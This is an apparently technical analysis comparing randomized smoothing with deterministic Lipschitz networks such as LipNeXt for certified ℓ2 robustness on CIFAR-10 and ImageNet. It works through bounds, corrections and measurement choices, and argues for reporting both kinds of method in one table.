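| Norm and pixel scale | ℓ2, pixels divided by 0.225 | the same | yes |
| Architecture | small ResNet, and a 110-layer one | small ResNet | on one curve |
| Training | Gaussian noise | robust training for its own verifier | no |
| Models per curve | one, with σ = 0.6 | one for each of three training radii | yes |
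| Largest possible radius | 2.29 | no limit | no |
| Guarantee | α = 0.001 per image | deterministic | correctable |

The 110-layer smoothed network had higher certified accuracy than all three deterministic networks at every radius, and the small smoothed network did so at all but the smallest radii. The statistical guarantee explains almost none of the advantage, since the correction for false certificates is 0.24 percentage points on 10,000 images. Choosing the best model at each radius doesn't explain it either, because each smoothing curve comes from a single model.

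"Every radius" needs a qualification, because smoothing with σ = 0.6 and 100,000 noisy copies cannot certify any radius above 2.29 on the plot's scale, or 0.51 in ordinary pixels. One of Wong and colleagues' networks was trained for a radius of 2.51. If it certifies even one image correctly at that radius, it beats both smoothed networks there.

The architecture match is also less certain than the plot suggests. The main text describes two base classifiers, one with the same small architecture as Wong and colleagues' networks and one with 110 layers, but the appendix lists a single 20-layer network for this comparison. Even if the architectures are identical, the training differs, so the result compares two complete methods, not the certifiers alone.

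The plot has no printed values, but Cohen and colleagues' main results allow a rough estimate. The plot's noise level is 0.135 in ordinary pixel units. Their 110-layer classifiers with σ = 0.12 and σ = 0.25 certify 60% and 61% of images at a radius of 0.25, so the large smoothed network on the plot probably certifies about 60% there. By linear interpolation, the larger LipNeXt trained without generated images certifies about 62% at the same radius. This deterministic network from 2026 would thus roughly match the smoothed network that beat Wong and colleagues' networks in 2019.

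The other two comparisons in the paper are less well matched. The network from Zhang and colleagues was a seven-layer perceptron with no robust training, and Cohen and colleagues certified it on only a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images. The network from Tsuzuku and colleagues classified photographs of house numbers. Cohen and colleagues note that the smoothed network was larger in both comparisons.

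### LipNeXt against smoothing on CIFAR-10

Cohen and colleagues' classifiers poorly represent smoothing, because better training soon raised the certified accuracy of smoothed classifiers. The table shows SmoothAdv's best certified accuracies from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, in per cent, with each model's clean accuracy in brackets.

| Training data | r = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
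|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 73 (85) | 58 (about 75) | 48 (75) | 38 (57) |
| With ImageNet pretraining | 80 (90) | 62 (81) | 52 (74) | 38 (54) |
| With pretraining and unlabeled images | 81 (91) | 63 (81) | 52 (72) | 37 (51) |

Adding both kinds of extra data raises SmoothAdv's certified accuracy by 8 points at a radius of 0.25 but lowers it by 1 point at a radius of 1.0. Adding only the unlabeled images raises it by 2 points at 1.0. Generated images help LipNeXt more as the radius grows, at least up to 108/255.

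Certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so smoothing results also give bounds at the three radii that Hu and colleagues report for LipNeXt. The next table gives these bounds for individual SmoothAdv models and for two of Carlini and colleagues' denoiser systems with fine-tuned classifiers.

| Model | Extra data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | none | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
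| LipNeXt, 256 million | none | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| SmoothAdv, best at 0.25 | none | 85 | 73 to 85 | 0 to 73 | 0 to 73 |
| SmoothAdv, σ = 0.25 | none | 82 | 52 to 82 | 52 to 73 | 52 to 73 |
| Denoiser and Wide-ResNet | none | 85.9 | 76.7 to 85.9 | 63.8 to 76.7 | 63.8 to 76.7 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | generated images | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
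| SmoothAdv, best at 0.25 | both kinds | 91 | 81 to 91 | 0 to 81 | 0 to 81 |
| Denoiser and vision transformer | ImageNet-21k | 91.2 | 79.3 to 91.2 | 65.5 to 79.3 | 65.5 to 79.3 |

Without extra data, the larger LipNeXt and the first SmoothAdv model both have 85% clean accuracy. At a radius of 0.25, SmoothAdv certifies 73% of images and LipNeXt about 62%, by interpolation. SmoothAdv's clean accuracy suggests a noise level of 0.12, which would limit its radii to 0.46. The lower bound on its certified accuracy at 72/255 is therefore zero, although that radius is only 0.03 larger than 0.25.

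At 108/255, the second SmoothAdv model is a better match for the smaller LipNeXt because their clean accuracies are 82% and 81.5%. The smoothed model certifies at least 52%, compared with 45.9% for LipNeXt. This lead of at least 6 points does not depend on interpolation.

The denoiser with a Wide-ResNet gives the clearest result. It beats the larger LipNeXt by at least 3.5 points at 36/255, 5.0 at 72/255 and 20.5 at 108/255, with slightly higher clean accuracy and no outside data. These minimum leads depend on the published smoothing figures being reproducible. When Delattre and colleagues reran another of these systems, the results fell short of the published figures by 2.3 points at r = 0.25 and 4.7 at r = 0.5. The same shortfalls here would reduce the minimum leads to about 1 point at 36/255, 0.3 at 72/255 and 16 at 108/255.

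Arguably, LipNeXt should have its generated images in this comparison, since they came from a diffusion model and the smoothing system's denoiser is also a diffusion model. With generated images, the LipNeXt of the same size has 88.2% clean accuracy, 2.3 points more than the smoothing system. The bounds no longer determine which method is ahead at 36/255 or 72/255, but smoothing still leads by at least 8.9 points at 108/255.

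The largest LipNeXt is closest in clean accuracy to the system with the vision transformer (92.7% against 91.2%). Smoothing leads in certified accuracy by at least 9.7 points at 108/255 and, by interpolation, by about 3 points at 36/255 and 9 points at 72/255. However, the transformer was trained on millions of real photographs outside CIFAR-10, so the extra data differs in type as well as amount.

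When a smoothing table shows only the best certified accuracy, clean accuracy can change which method is preferable. With both kinds of extra data, SmoothAdv reaches 63% certified accuracy at r = 0.5, so at the smaller radius of 108/255 it certifies at least 7 points more than the largest LipNeXt. But its clean accuracy is 81%, nearly 12 points below LipNeXt's. Someone who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer LipNeXt.

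The comparison still does not control for model selection, network size or compute. Model selection may slightly inflate SmoothAdv's figures, but its networks are far smaller than LipNeXt's, so matching network size would probably help smoothing.

### LipNeXt against smoothing on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues trained one of their two ImageNet networks for a radius of 1 because smoothing papers use that radius, but their ImageNet table contains no smoothing results. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers allow a comparison without extra training data on either side. In the table here, the smoothing figures at positive radii include the correction for false certificates on 500 images, which lowers them by about one percentage point.

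| Classifier | Passes per certificate | Clean | r = 0.14 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, trained for 36/255 | 1 | 57.0 | 41.2 | at most 41.2 |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.50 | 100,100 | 57 | at least 45 | 36 |
| LipNeXt, trained for 1 | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 to 41.0 | 22.4 |
| Smoothed, σ = 1.00 | 100,100 | 44 | at least 37 | 32 |

The smoothed classifier with σ = 1.00 has about 10 percentage points more certified accuracy than LipNeXt at radius 1, and 3 points more clean accuracy. The classifier with σ = 0.50 leads by more on both measures. At a radius of about 1.7, the σ = 1.00 classifier still certifies as many images as LipNeXt does at radius 1.

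The result at 36/255 is less certain. The smoothed classifier with σ = 0.50 has the same clean accuracy as LipNeXt and leads it by at least about 4 points in certified accuracy, but it was tested on only 500 images, so the margin of error is about 4.4 points. The true lead is probably larger, because the 4 points are based on the smoothing result at a radius of 0.5, which is more than three times 36/255. The SmoothAdv results remove most of this doubt. One SmoothAdv ImageNet model certifies 56% at r = 0.5 with 65% clean accuracy, so it leads LipNeXt by about 14 points at 36/255 after the correction. Picking that model from 24 candidates could account for about 2 of those points.

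The smoothing and LipNeXt results probably both use 224 × 224 images, but Hu and colleagues do not state their input size or number of test images. If their images were smaller, LipNeXt's radii would be harder to certify than they appear, and smoothing's lead would shrink.

The 2019 figures also understate what smoothing can do now. Carlini and colleagues' results at r = 0.5 and r = 1.5 imply certified accuracy of at least 71.1% at radius 36/255 and at least 38.1% at radius 1, compared with 41.2% and 22.4% for LipNeXt. However, their classifier was trained on a larger image collection than LipNeXt. Lei and colleagues' 2025 network improved on Carlini and colleagues' results by an average of 5.3 percentage points. The 2026 results of Lin and colleagues do not belong in this comparison because they lack a valid guarantee.

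LipNeXt raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from the 14.2% of LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network, to 22.4%, and clean accuracy from 18.8% to 41.0%. Size alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap to the smoothed ResNet-50's corrected 36% at radius 1. Doubling LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 1.3 points. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 10 more doublings, or roughly a thousand times as many parameters. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that Lipschitz networks also need better training methods, more data or tighter certificates.

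Matching the number of passes would reverse the result. With α = 0.001, CERTIFY needs at least 10 noisy copies to certify any radius, even if every copy gets the same label. To certify a radius of 1 with σ = 1.00, it needs at least 40. With fewer copies, smoothing can't certify any input at that radius, so LipNeXt wins. This comparison is somewhat unfair to smoothing, because a pass through a 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt takes far more computation than a pass through a ResNet-50 with about 26 million parameters.

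### How each side describes the other

Hu and colleagues discuss smoothing in an appendix and give two reasons for treating it separately. The first is that a smoothing certificate can be false. They put the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1% and call smoothing "unsuitable for security-critical applications" that need absolute guarantees. They add that a lower rate would require many more noisy copies, but lowering α from 0.001 to 10⁻⁷ takes only about 2.3 times as many to keep the same maximum radius.

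Their second reason is that certification takes so much computation that most tests have used 1,000 images or fewer. That is accurate for ImageNet but not for CIFAR-10, where both Cohen and colleagues and Salman and colleagues ran certification on all 10,000 images.

LipNeXt's guarantee depends on numerical precision, because its radii are calculated as if its matrices were exactly orthogonal. To save time, the training algorithm approximates the matrix exponential that keeps them orthogonal, and it corrects the accumulated error once per epoch. Hu and colleagues train in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits, and do not state the precision they use for certification. If rounding raised each layer's Lipschitz constant to 1.002, the constant for 32 layers could reach 1.07, and the reported radii would be up to 7% too large. Computing the certificates in higher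 precision and measuring each matrix's deviation from orthogonality would show whether the reported radii are too large.

Brau and colleagues also rank smoothing below Lipschitz networks. Their table of defences gives verification and Lipschitz networks a full check mark for certification, but gives smoothing a check mark in brackets. Yet smoothing meets their informal definition of certifiability, which requires robustness only "up to a prescribed confidence level". They say Lipschitz networks overcome two drawbacks of smoothing, the amount of computation it needs and its probabilistic guarantee. But the table has no column for certified accuracy, where smoothing does better.

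Smoothing papers also contain outdated claims. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that smoothing was the only certified defence shown to be feasible on full-resolution ImageNet, which was true then. In 2026, Lin and colleagues wrote that deterministic methods often have trouble scaling to large modern networks. They cited work from 2017 to 2019, although Hu and colleagues had presented a 2-billion-parameter Lipschitz network a few months earlier. A more defensible criticism today is that Lipschitz networks scale but certify fewer images.

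Papers partly use such descriptions in place of measurements. Salman and colleagues' main ℓ2 tables compare SmoothAdv only with Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers, and Hu and colleagues' tables compare LipNeXt only with other Lipschitz networks. Each paper can report the best results in its table without showing how the other kind of method performs.

### One table or two

Separate tables have some advantages. A smoothing certificate covers an ideal majority vote, which a user who runs PREDICT with few noisy copies may not get under attack, and a shared column hides this. A shared table also makes smoothing's zeros at radii beyond the sampling limit look like measured failures, and it can list a method that takes one pass beside one that takes 100,000 without showing the difference in computation.

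Putting randomized smoothing and deterministic certifiers in separate tables hides differences much larger than the statistical uncertainty. On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing's certified accuracy is about 10 percentage points higher than LipNeXt's, even after correcting for false certificates. Someone choosing a defence has to compare the two kinds of method, and without a shared table they will probably use results that nobody has made comparable.

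A single table is therefore more useful for ℓ2 results if it shows the corrected smoothing figures, each model's clean accuracy, the number of test images and the number of passes. It should mark radii beyond the sampling limit as missing instead of zero. Methods whose failure probability does not cover all their errors, such as surrogate networks without a correction, still belong in a separate table.

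The final table lists each measurement choice, the kind of method it tends to favor, and an example of the size of its effect. The examples come from different experiments, so their effects cannot be added together.

| Measuring choice | Tends to favor | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 noisy copies instead of 1,000 | smoothing | 78.1% instead of 0% at r = 1.5 for MNIST stumps with σ = 0.5 |
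| Radii beyond the sampling limit | deterministic | smoothing loses 65.3 points at r = 2.0 for the same stumps |
| α = 10⁻⁷ instead of 0.001 | deterministic, slightly | one radius falls from 0.316 to 0.313 |
| No correction for false certificates | smoothing, slightly | 0.24 points on 10,000 images, 1.09 on 500 |
| Counting abstentions as errors | deterministic | 2.4 to 9.6 points at r = 0 on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian training |
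| Reporting radii only up to 108/255 | deterministic | omits all radii above 0.42, where smoothing is strongest |
| Radii in standardized pixels | the method that reports them | radii look 4 to 5 times as large |
| Larger input images | the method that uses them | 7 times the radius for 224 × 224 instead of 32 × 32 |
| Converting ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞ | networks trained for ℓ∞ | 25 to 30% for smoothing at 8/255, against 35.8% and 40.4% |
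| Best model at each radius | the method with more models, often smoothing | up to 22 points above Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 |
| Average certified radius | deterministic if sampling limits the radii, smoothing if σ is large | 1.6 when sampled, at least 2.1 when exact, for the same stumps |
| Testing on 500 images | neither | margin of about ±4.4 points |
| Extra training data | the method that has it | 11.6 points for LipNeXt at 108/255, 8 for SmoothAdv at 0.25 |
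| Equal number of passes | deterministic | smoothing with σ = 1.00 certifies nothing at r = 1 with fewer than 40 copies |
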